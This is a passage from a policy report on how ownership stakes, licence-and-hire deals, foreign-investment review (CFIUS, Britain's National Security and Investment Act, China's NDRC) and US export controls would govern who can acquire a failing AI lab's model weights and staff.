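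FTX's creditors had little reason to contest the exclusion of bidders, because the estate already expected to repay its customers in full. Creditors who expected to recover only thirty cents on the dollar would have a strong reason to ask the judge why a rich bidder had been left out. The founders' right to refuse a new shareholder would also be much less useful if the lab itself were bankrupt, because a buyer of the model weights doesn't become a shareholder. The estate would choose that buyer, under the court's supervision.

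### What a minority shareholder gets

ATIC bought a claim on Anthropic's future profits and on anything left if the company were wound up. The purchase did not include a copy of Anthropic's model, Claude, or any right to use it on better terms than other customers.

Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, has arranged its shares so that outside investors can't take control, even by voting together. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the structure, based on the prospectus. On general matters, the ordinary shares, called Class A, carry 49.9% of the votes in total, and a single special share held by a company belonging to the seven founders carries the other 50.1%. A separate trust elects and removes most of the board. If a Gulf fund held 3% of the Class A shares, it would have about 1.5% of the vote.

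International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes a class of non-voting shares, held largely by strategic partners, that generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If a technology company in need of cash sold its non-voting shares to a foreign fund, the fund could therefore gain voting rights that the seller didn't have.

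One provision in the same filing matters more in a crisis, because founders are more likely to leave a failing lab. If the company that holds the founders' special share has fewer than three founders left for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the share for nothing. Ordinary shareholders could hold most of the votes about eighteen months after the number of founders falls below three. The trust's power over the board comes from a different share, which would remain.

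Large investors in private companies often negotiate for regular financial reports, and sometimes for a board seat or the right to send an observer. Such rights can determine whether CFIUS may review a small stake. ATIC's stake was too small to trigger the mandatory filing for foreign governments. Whether it came with any information rights does not appear to be public, and neither do the terms of other Gulf funds' later investments in Anthropic.

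A board observer would probably hear when the next model is due, how much it will cost to train and about any serious security failure. Knowing this is not the same as having the weights, but it could be very valuable to a government building its own AI industry, or to a fund deciding what to bid if the lab runs out of money.

### The funds and what they own

Mubadala invests for the government of Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In 2024, Mubadala and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, launched MGX, an AI investment firm that has become the most important Gulf investor in American labs. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, attended MGX's first board meeting of 2026, according to *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s first board meeting of 2026* (2026), a report by the Emirati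 state news agency, WAM.

Unlike a typical sovereign wealth fund, MGX also raises money from outside investors. In July 2026 it closed a $49 billion fund with investors from Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*. This makes ownership harder for CFIUS to assess, because the committee may need to know who the outside investors are and what rights they have.

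Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), backs the AI company Humain. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund is the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA). Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) lists most of the holdings in the table below, but most of the stake sizes are not public.

| Investor | Who is behind it | Known investments in US frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
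| MGX | Mubadala and G42, with outside investors | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI |
| ATIC Third International | Government of Abu Dhabi | Anthropic shares bought from FTX in 2024 |
| QIA | Government of Qatar | Anthropic and xAI |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia's PIF | xAI |

Elon Musk's xAI has since merged with his rocket company SpaceX, which is now listed, so xAI's investors have presumably received shares in a much broader business. Muppidi's *OpenAI Has Discussed Raising Money From Saudi Arabia, Indian Investors* reported that PIF has also talked to OpenAI about funding, but it isn't clear whether the talks led to anything.

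MGX has invested repeatedly in all three labs. It co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, joined the $65 billion round in May and bought more shares when the company listed. In between, it co-led a $122 billion round at OpenAI. MGX says it had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic alone by November 19 (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*).

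Anthropic changed its position on Gulf money before it took any. In July 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to staff that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that staying at the frontier without it would be substantially harder. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) quotes the leaked message, in which Amodei conceded that the money would enrich "dictators". *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*, a repost of a press report, reports that he wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" so that investors wouldn't gain leverage over the company.

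Two months later Anthropic named QIA as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source the company had previously ignored. Abu Dhabi had by then been a shareholder for well over a year. Its $500 million had gone to FTX's creditors, so Anthropic had gained a Gulf state as a part-owner without receiving any of the money. The same can happen to any lab with a shareholder in financial trouble, and once the lab's shares trade on an exchange, it generally can't refuse a buyer.

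### Cerebras and Microsoft

G42 also invested in Cerebras, a Californian AI chipmaker that competes with Nvidia. CFIUS reviewed the investment, and Cerebras needed the matter settled before it could go public. CFIUS cleared the investment on March 31, 2025, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a staff report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority. Reuters had earlier reported, in an article cited in the report's notes, that Cerebras would likely postpone its listing because of the delay.

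Unlike a bankrupt lab, Cerebras could wait for clearance because it was a working business and could keep paying its engineers. Since the clearance, it has expanded into the UAE, where it is hiring engineers and plans to build a supercomputer. Foreign investment can evidently lead a company to put staff and equipment in the investor's country even when the investor doesn't control the company.

In April 2024 Microsoft announced G42's best-known American deal, a $1.5 billion investment in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments in a binding agreement, whose text does not appear to be public.

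Under this arrangement, the American company can see what the foreign company's board is doing. A customer can also use a model through a cloud service without receiving the weights, and the cloud provider can cut off the customer's access. A distressed sale of the weights would give the American side neither advantage unless the government required them in a national security agreement.

Whether such conditions work depends on who gets the assets the foreign company gives up. The Senate staff report, which relies heavily on press coverage, says that G42 committed to sell its Chinese holdings to gain access to American technology. It then cites a 2024 Bloomberg article about Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, taking over G42's China fund. If that is right, G42 technically kept its promise, but the holdings stayed in Abu Dhabi. A government that wants a real separation also has to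 specify who may buy the assets.

### Quicker review for trusted investors

In February 2025 President Trump issued his America First Investment Policy, which called for closer scrutiny of Chinese investment and easier treatment for allies. It directed CFIUS to create a "fast-track" process, based on "objective standards", for investors from certain allied and partner countries, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Gibson Dunn Discusses CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Those investors had to keep their distance from America's adversaries. The Treasury announced a pilot on May 8, 2025, and invited several frequent filers to comment on it, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Advances CFIUS Known Investor Program and Requests Public Input* (2026).

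The full version is called the Known Investor Program. A fund would send CFIUS detailed information about itself before it had a particular deal in mind. When it later made a bid, the committee would already know who owned the fund and how it made decisions, and could concentrate on the target. The fund would still need clearance for each deal.

On February 6, 2026, the Treasury asked for public comments on the Known Investor Program and published its proposed entry criteria for the first time. Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) notes that the criteria concern the investor's record with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties or to countries that the US classes as adversaries, and don't limit the programme to named countries. Mondaq's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* describes one of the five groups of questions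 as covering "verifiable distance from adversary countries". Others cover the investor's legal structure, staff and dealings with the US government.

The law firm Pillsbury describes the criteria as strict and says applicants would have to supply far more information than a normal filing requires. It expects the main beneficiaries to be frequent filers from countries that CFIUS regards as low risk. Mubadala might well fit that description. MGX would have more to explain, because the head of G42 sits on its board and American officials have worried about G42's past dealings with Chinese companies.

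The comment period on the CFIUS Known Investor Program closed on March 18, 2026, according to Diaz and Pirson in *CFIUS Looking to Fast Track Transactions*. That month, HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) still referred to the programme's "eventual launch". It is unclear whether the Treasury has opened the programme since, so a Gulf fund planning a bid in December 2026 can't count on it.

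Even a working programme would help less in a bankruptcy than its name suggests. CFIUS would still have to learn what the lab's models can do and decide what conditions to attach, and it can't start either task until a fund picks a target. A state fund seeking control would also normally still face the second 45-day stage. The programme would be more useful to funds buying small stakes, and to an estate choosing between two foreign bidders, because the estate would know that CFIUS had already examined one of them.

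### Whether Gulf money is safe money

The argument for accepting these investors starts with their behaviour so far. MGX has backed three competing labs, which makes more sense if it wants a return from AI whichever lab wins than if it is trying to capture one of them. QIA's reported reason for investing in Anthropic was similarly commercial. Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025) cites a person familiar with the deal, who said the fund saw large language models as basic infrastructure, like mobile networks. None of the Gulf funds is publicly known to have tried to obtain a lab's weights.

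Supporters can also point out that the UAE is an American security partner, that the labs need the money and that the law offers ways to manage the risk without much burdening a fund that wants only a return. The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026) quotes MGX welcoming Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research". Such praise is easy to post on social media, but it at least doesn't conflict with the lab's own aims.

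If MGX has even modest information rights at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, it may be able to compare the three rivals' costs and plans, which the labs can't lawfully do among themselves. The fund's chair is also responsible for his country's national security, and he probably considers both roles together at times.

The Senate Banking Democrats make two further objections, which rest on different evidence. One is about China. According to the staff report, US intelligence officials reportedly caught G42 supplying American technology that China used to improve its missiles. The report also says that Peng Xiao built close business relationships with Huawei and the genetics company BGI, and previously ran a social media app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool. If the missile account is accurate, G42 has already passed on the kind of technology that the controls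 are meant to protect. But the public knows of that account only through press reports about classified assessments, and can't check it.

For model weights this would be the most serious objection, since an inspector can count the chips in an Abu Dhabi data centre but can't easily check for copies of a file.

The other objection is about conflicts of interest in Washington. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. The staff report says at least $187 million of it reportedly went to Trump family entities up front, and at least $31 million to the family of Steve Witkoff, who became the president's special envoy. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, then joined World Liberty's board. In May 2025 World Liberty announced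 that MGX would use World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

The report lists ten decisions since then that helped the UAE or its business partners. They include the Cerebras clearance, the fast-track pilot, permission for G42 to buy 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips and MGX's acquisition of a 15% stake in TikTok's American business. The staff conclude that the pattern raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme.

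The sequence of events doesn't show that one thing caused another. The staff note that the Treasury announced its pilot less than a week after the $2 billion deal, but Trump had already ordered a fast track in February, so the idea can't have come from that deal, though the purchase of the 49% stake did come before that order. Some of the ten decisions also had American supporters with their own reasons. The National reports that strict limits on chip exports had irked Nvidia and Microsoft, which feared the rules would weaken American influence. Two of the most important openings to Abu Dhabi, the FTX sale and Microsoft's investment in G42, happened in 2024 under President Biden. The staff report is partisan and gives little space to such explanations.

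Still, the conflict of interest exists whether or not it changed any decision. CFIUS works in secret and rarely explains its decisions, and its hardest cases go to the president. If a fund chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bid for a failing lab, the final decision could fall to a president whose family has reportedly received a large sum from the sheikh's company. Rival bidders and Congress would have little reason to trust a clearance, because they could not easily tell an honest one from a corrupt one.

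### How a passive investor could become an active one

Most of the reassuring evidence comes from years when the labs were growing and could choose among investors. Anthropic could insist on purely financial terms in 2025 because many others wanted to invest. A lab that can't make its next payment to a cloud provider has much less bargaining power, and an existing shareholder is an obvious source of help.

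Such a shareholder also has a strong motive to lend. Creditors are paid before shareholders in a bankruptcy, and iRobot's shareholders got nothing, so a fund with billions of dollars in a failing lab could lose all of it. The fund might offer a rescue loan secured on the model weights and ask for a board seat in return. Under the CFIUS lending rule, the board seat could trigger an early review. Without the seat, CFIUS generally would not review the loan until default was imminent, when the fund might be the only party still willing to pay the lab's wages.

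Even these funds could support a frontier lab only up to a point. Semafor put Anthropic's spending on computing alone at $1.25 billion a month or more in mid-2026, or at least $15 billion a year. MGX plans to invest around $10 billion annually over the next few years, according to NDTV. MGX could easily afford a failed lab's assets, but to keep training frontier models with them, it would need partners or more money from the governments behind it.

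### Situational Awareness and the American buyers

In July 2026 another Anthropic shareholder, the hedge fund Situational Awareness, ran short of cash. The fund, founded by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had borrowed from banks against its holdings. After it lost money on several large positions, the banks pressured it and it sold its listed shares to the hedge fund Citadel, Semafor reported.

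Situational Awareness also owned shares in Anthropic, which had not yet listed. It reportedly agreed to sell $3.5 billion of them to a group that included the American venture capital firms Greenoaks and Sequoia, then withdrew. The shares were a little under 0.4% of the company at its May valuation. The planned sale was four times the size of the sale in which ATIC became an Anthropic shareholder, and Situational Awareness found American buyers almost immediately.

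A seller in that position doesn't need to sell to a Gulf fund and risk a CFIUS review. But Greenoaks and Sequoia were bidding for shares in a company that was about to list at an enormous valuation. If a lab's revenue had collapsed and its researchers were leaving, American venture firms would probably be much slower to bid, and a state fund with goals beyond financial return might be the only bidder left.

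## Technology companies that hire the team and license the models

American buyers may be slow to bid for a lab whose researchers are leaving, but large technology companies have repeatedly made licence-and-hire deals with start-ups while the researchers were still there. After such a deal, the start-up continues under its existing owners, and anyone who buys it later, in bankruptcy or otherwise, gets only what is left.

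### How the deal works

Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection, whose main product was the chatbot Pi, is the best documented of its kind because Britain's merger regulator investigated it. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes five parts of the deal but blacks out the prices.

1. Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring of the staff. The job offers depended on this waiver.
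2. Microsoft made individual offers to the employees. Almost the whole team moved, including two of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan.
3. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement.
4. Microsoft increased a credit line it had already given Inflection and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money.
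5. Microsoft agreed to lend Inflection some of its own former engineers for a transition period, since the new staff needed their help.

Press reports in 2024 put the total at about $650 million, nearly all of it for the licence. The start-up receives the licence fee and can pass it on to its investors, while the buyer rewards the staff with new pay packages.

Microsoft told the regulator that it needed the licence so that the staff it hired from Inflection could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. It didn't want Inflection's chatbot, Pi, or its users, and had no use for the rest of the company, because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot. Inflection kept ownership of Pi and its models, appointed a new chief executive and turned to business customers. Five months later it announced a limit on free users' messages to Pi to save computing power.

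### Four deals, and how much distress there was

Amazon's deal with Adept in June 2024 followed the same pattern on a smaller scale, and Adept's investors got back little more than they had put in. Google's deal with Character.AI that August was much larger. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired about 30 researchers along with the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, both former Google employees. Most of Character.AI's staff stayed, but the company said it would rely more on other developers' models.

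Nvidia's deal with Groq, a company that designs chips for running trained AI models, was bigger than the other three put together. The National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal* gives two reported values, $17 billion and $20 billion. The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia’s $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal* reports that Groq's chief executive, chief operating officer and most of its software engineers and hardware designers joined Nvidia.

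| Start-up and buyer | Reported payment | Who moved | What the start-up kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Microsoft (March 2024) | About $650 million | Almost the whole team | Pi and its models, under new managers |
| Adept, Amazon (June 2024) | About $330 million | The chief executive and other key staff | Ownership of the technology Amazon licensed |
| Character.AI, Google (August 2024) | About $2.7 billion | The founders and about 30 researchers | Its app, its users and most of its staff |
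| Groq, Nvidia (December 2025) | $17 billion to $20 billion | Two top executives and most engineers | Its cloud computing business |

None of the four start-ups appears to have been insolvent at the time. Groq was clearly not in distress, because Nvidia paid at least twice its last valuation of roughly $7 billion. Adept was closer to a distressed sale, because its investors only got their money back, and investors in a celebrated start-up usually accept that only when they no longer expect a better outcome.

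It is less clear how distressed Inflection was. The Competition and Markets Authority found that its chatbot, Pi, had failed to attract or keep many users, and that Inflection would have had significant difficulty winning customers from its rivals. But nobody argued to the regulator that Inflection would have failed without Microsoft, an argument companies under investigation sometimes make to win clearance. The regulator also redacted much of the passage on Inflection's difficulties from its published decision, so outsiders can't tell how much longer the company could have operated.

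Character.AI reportedly struggled to pay for training its own models, yet Google paid well over twice the company's last known valuation. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI are better described as behind their competitors in an expensive field than as distressed.

### Why merger review comes late

US law requires companies to report large acquisitions to the antitrust authorities and wait before closing. Lawyers generally treat an exclusive licence, but not a non-exclusive one, as the purchase of an asset, and hiring staff isn't an acquisition. A buyer can therefore hire a team and license its technology non-exclusively without filing. Groq made no filing for its deal with Nvidia.

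The authorities can still investigate a deal afterwards. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began looking at Amazon's hiring from Adept and the accompanying licence (Computerworld, *Microsoft-Inflection deal is a merger, but that’s OK, says UK*). No case against Amazon appears to have followed. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was looking into Google's deal with Character.AI.

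The Justice Department opened an inquiry into the Groq deal shortly after its announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq* cites two people with knowledge of the inquiry, who said the department might fine Nvidia but would probably not make it undo the deal. Nvidia had announced in March 2026 that it was building Groq's technology into a new computing platform, so an order to separate the two would already be hard to carry out.

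Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal regard such deals as effectively mergers and have asked the authorities to investigate. Nvidia says that it bought a licence and hired some engineers, and that Groq remains independent. Groq still sells cloud computing, and in August 2026 it announced a $350 million funding round, but Nvidia planned to take part in the round, which makes Groq look less independent.

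British law gave the Competition and Markets Authority more scope to review the deal. The authority can review a deal when two "enterprises" come under common control, and an enterprise can be all or part of a business's activities, whatever legal entity carries them on. Microsoft argued that it had acquired only inputs to a business, not an enterprise, because employees had resigned individually, no minimum number had to accept its job offers, and Inflection still owned everything it had built.

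The regulator disagreed because Microsoft had gained a team with its projects, priorities and ways of working already in place, which it could not have got by hiring the same number of engineers on the open market. The regulator found that the team and its shared know-how would have counted as an enterprise even without the licence.

It then cleared the deal because Pi was too small to matter to competition. Microsoft's share of UK visits to AI chatbots, counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's, was between 60% and 70%, and Pi added less than five percentage points. The decision came on September 4, 2024, five and a half months after the deal took effect. Such reviews are unlikely to stop many rescues, because merger regulators look at whether customers would lose a useful competitor, and a failing lab is a weak one.

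The British reasoning would matter more in a security review, because it could bring some hiring within CFIUS's powers. If American officials also treated a whole team as a business, they could review a foreign company's hiring of a failing lab's engineers, but no public CFIUS case has gone that far. Until one does, they would have to rely on export controls, including the deemed export rules, which cover the release of technology to foreigners inside the United States.

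### What a later buyer finds

Licence-and-hire deals tend to come before bankruptcy because the people who can agree to them benefit from acting early. Founders get senior jobs instead of spending months in court, and investors get paid while the technology is still worth something. The buyer gets the team intact and doesn't have to outbid anyone at a public auction. A foreign bidder who waits for the auction arrives after the team has been hired and the models licensed.

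Once the team leaves, the lab's remaining assets lose value quickly. The Competition and Markets Authority reasoned that existing intellectual property in this field is unlikely to stay competitive unless a team with the right expertise keeps developing the product. A bankruptcy estate can still sell the weights, but a large American company may already hold a licence to them and employ the only people who know how to improve them. Character.AI lost its leadership this way twice, first to Google and then, just before the bankruptcy, to Disney.

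These deals appeal to American security officials because the know-how stays with a domestic company. But the weights remain on the servers of a smaller firm with fewer engineers to protect them, and they may still be good enough for a foreign buyer who wants a working model and has little interest in the next one.

Creditors have more reason to complain. If a lab spends its licence fee on buying out investors and later goes bankrupt, little may be left for its suppliers and lenders. US bankruptcy law lets an estate try to recover payments made in the two years before the filing if the company was insolvent and received less than fair value in return, and state laws often extend the period to four years. Character.AI filed about two years and two months after its deal with Google, too late for the federal rule but probably not for state law. Its estate would also have to show that the company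 was insolvent in August 2024 or that the payments made it so. That seems hard to show for a company that had just received a reported $2.7 billion, unless it paid out nearly all of the money almost immediately.

### SoftBank and Graphcore

SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, bought all of Graphcore, an AI chip designer in Bristol, in 2024. Graphcore had hoped to compete with Nvidia, and investors once valued it at about $2.8 billion. In 2022 it sold $2.7 million in products and lost about $205 million, and it warned that it needed new funding to keep going. SoftBank didn't disclose the price, but press reports put it at around $600 million, less than the roughly $700 million Graphcore had raised.

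SoftBank bought Graphcore in a distressed sale while the company was still operating and had not gone bankrupt. Graphcore became a subsidiary and kept its name and Bristol headquarters. SoftBank had a use for the engineers because it already controlled Arm, the British company whose chip designs are used in most of the world's phones. A buyer with less use for the team might have waited for an insolvency and bid for the patents.

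The purchase came under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, Britain's nearest equivalent to the CFIUS laws. A buyer who takes more than 25% of a company in a sensitive sector must notify the government and wait for approval, and a deal completed without it is void. The rule covered seventeen sectors in 2024, including AI and computing hardware. British buyers must notify too, so a foreign bidder can't avoid the rule by setting up a British company.

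The British government has 30 working days for an initial review, can take another 30, and can then add 45, or more if the buyer agrees. It does not appear to have published any order blocking SoftBank's purchase of Graphcore or attaching conditions to it. SoftBank was a familiar owner from an allied country, and Graphcore's chips had sold badly, so the outcome is weak evidence of how Britain would treat a bid from the Gulf or China for a leading model developer.

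The act also covers assets, including information and techniques with economic value. Buyers of assets don't have to notify the government, but it can call in the deal for review, generally for up to five years after completion. In July 2022, the government blocked a deal under the act for the first time. It stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensor technology to a company in Beijing, although the deal involved no shares or takeover.

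That precedent makes Britain's position on model weights clearer than America's. If a failing London lab licensed a copy of its weights to a foreign company, ministers could probably block the licence, whereas CFIUS might first have to show that the licence disguised the purchase of a business. Britain's powers, like America's, do not seem to cover hiring, because an engineer who changes jobs transfers neither a company nor an asset.

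### Manus and China's power to reverse a sale

Meta's purchase of Manus in December 2025 is the best recent evidence of what happens when a government orders a buyer to give back an AI company after the two have begun to merge. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as screening job applicants or planning a trip. It was not in distress, and days before the sale it claimed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, according to Fortune (2025).

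Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao founded Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, in Beijing in 2022 and moved its headquarters to Singapore around mid-2025 (HaystackID, 2026). The American venture firm Benchmark had led a funding round before the move. Meta then paid about $2 billion for Manus. It promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China (Fortune, 2025).

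On January 8, 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus. Officials summoned the two founders to Beijing in March and later barred them from leaving mainland China. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, issued a notice prohibiting the acquisition and telling the parties to cancel it (CGTN, *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation*, 2026). Meta said it had complied fully with the law.

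*The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains the rules behind the order. They took effect in 2021 and require a foreign investor to file before taking control of a business in sectors such as key technologies or important information technology. Control includes material influence over a company's personnel or technology, so a licence-and-hire deal might well qualify. The three stages of review last up to 15, 30 and 60 business days, or about five months in total, with extensions in special circumstances. The authorities can then clear the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it, and they can order the parties to restore the situation that existed before the sale.

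CFIUS guards American businesses against foreign buyers, and here the NDRC, a Chinese agency, used a similar power against an American buyer. CFIUS has also reversed completed deals. In 2019 it pressed the Chinese company Kunlun into agreeing to sell the dating app Grindr, two years after its purchase closed. The NDRC's action against the Manus deal was new in how far it reached beyond China's borders, since on paper a company in Singapore had sold itself to a company in the United States.

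The NDRC gave almost no reasons. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, infers that officials looked past Manus's Singapore registration because the company had developed its technology substantially in China, with a Chinese team and data connected to China. On that reading, a lab that started in China could need Beijing's approval even if it went bankrupt elsewhere. Weiheng Chen of the law firm Wilson Sonsini expects Chinese approval to become a regular condition in cross-border technology deals, according to HaystackID. A bankruptcy estate with only a few weeks of cash would struggle to wait for that approval.

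### Giving back know-how

Beijing gave Meta several weeks to restore Manus's Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology from its systems, according to The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*. Meta could return Manus's shares and staff, but its own engineers would still remember how the product worked. Meta had also already put the technology into some of its own products, and Benchmark and other investors had received their money.

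The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* cites a person briefed on the NDRC's thinking who said that a finished deal is hard to unwind. The person saw the order mainly as a warning to others and a bargaining chip before a summit with President Trump.

The separation went ahead anyway. In June Meta cut Manus and its employees off from internal data, and Meta staff received guidance not to start new projects with Manus's tools. That month The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) relayed a report that early backers, including Tencent and the venture firms HSG and ZhenFund, planned to buy the company for $2 billion. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. By July Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder, according to Dina's *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest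 shareholder* (2026).

Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) announced that the company would delete what certain users had created since Meta acquired it on December 29, 2025. The deletion was meant to satisfy regulators in places the company didn't name. Those users could save a copy first and restore it two days later. On September 1, about four months after the order, Manus said it was independent again under its founding team.

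In October, Manus's parent company said it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, joined by Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund. Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026) cites AFP as saying that founders and investors had bought the company back. Neither the final price nor any independent check of what Meta deleted appears to be public.

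China got the company back, which is more than the sceptics expected, but nobody outside Meta can say how much of Manus's know-how stayed there. The deal was also easier to reverse than the sale of a frontier lab would be. Manus's value reportedly lay largely in software that coordinates several AI models, whereas a buyer who copied a frontier lab's weights could keep using the whole product after returning the company.

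Beijing had other advantages that a government trying to reverse a distressed sale would probably lack. The two founders were in China and couldn't leave, and wealthy former shareholders were ready to buy the business because it was growing. After a bankruptcy sale, the estate would already have paid the proceeds to creditors, the old shareholders would not want to buy back a failed company, and many of the engineers would be working elsewhere. The US president could order the foreign owner to sell, as Trump did with HieFo after a CFIUS review, but the sale would depend on an acceptable buyer still wanting what was left.

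## Rules on moving model weights and data abroad, 2025 to 2026

China's order in the Manus case covered both the company and its technology. In the United States, separate agencies handle the two. CFIUS reviews foreign ownership, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether technology may leave the country or reach foreign nationals inside it. CFIUS might therefore let a foreign fund own a lab that still needs a licence to send its weights to the fund's home country. CFIUS may be unable to review a deal in which a foreign company gets only a non-exclusive copy of the weights, which would leave export controls as the main way to stop it.

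As of early December 2026, no US rule in force appears to control model weights specifically. An earlier rule that did remained in the regulations for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Much of the rule dealt with chips, but it also controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers have not published the weights.

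Exporters look up a technology's classification number on a control list to find out where they need a licence to send it. The new number for model weights was 4E091. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), it covered the weights of a closed model if training, including any later fine-tuning, took 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) or more. An operation is roughly one step of arithmetic. The category did not necessarily cover the model's architecture or the code around it. In January 2025, BIS did not believe that any model met the test, but it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

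BIS exempted published weights from the control. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the largest published one, so the real threshold would rise as larger open-weight models were published. An older closed model might therefore have dropped out of the control during a bankruptcy case because somebody else had published one trained with more computation. A closed model built on a published one was also exempt if the extra training stayed within 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher.

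The rule formally required a licence to send covered weights to any country, but it made sending them to a short list of close allies fairly easy. BIS would normally refuse applications for everywhere else. A buyer in an allied country lost the advantage if its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) counts 19 low-risk destinations, 25 embargoed ones and a middle tier of all other countries. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were in the middle tier. A Gulf fund that bought a failed frontier lab under this rule would probably have had to leave the weights in the United States.

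BIS claimed authority over weights trained abroad if the developer had used chips subject to US controls. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese company that would need a US licence to transfer its own model to another Chinese company inside China. BIS probably could not have enforced that. But a bankrupt lab in London or Paris would have found it harder to ignore the rule, which would have given American officials a say in sales that CFIUS can't review.

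### From non-enforcement to repeal

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. BIS (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The Commerce Department could not repeal the AI Diffusion Rule by press release. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the department's blanket promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress.

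The formal repeal came on November 19, 2026, when BIS published an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule removes category 4E091 and the claim of jurisdiction over weights trained abroad. The rule adds no new control on weights because it covers chips and who may use them remotely. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and does not appear to have issued a separate rule on weights.

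The AI Diffusion Rule existed for eighteen months without being enforced, and that could still cause trouble for the buyer of a failed lab. Pillsbury (2026) pointed out in May that the government has five years to pursue a violation, although companies could argue that they had relied on the press release. A lab that copied a covered model to a data centre in Dubai in March 2026 without a licence was probably safe then and probably still is. But a provision called General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from selling, storing or using an item they know was exported illegally, so a careful buyer would ask where the copies had been.

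BIS has reinterpreted its older rules before. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the bureau now holds that its 2023 rules already barred a Chinese company from being the main user of a foreign data centre's advanced chips. Many companies had thought such rentals were legal.

### What still applies to weights

Unpublished weights are still technology under US export rules, even though the control list no longer mentions them. Companies can send unlisted technology to most of the world without a licence, with exceptions that depend on the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) notes that BIS issued a reminder about restricted users and uses when it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule.

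| Control | What needs a licence | Effect on a sale of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Barred destinations | Nearly anything sent to Cuba, Iran or North Korea | Excludes few realistic bidders |
| Listed parties | Technology for companies on the Entity List and some other lists | Stops a sale to Huawei, for example, but not to an unlisted competitor |
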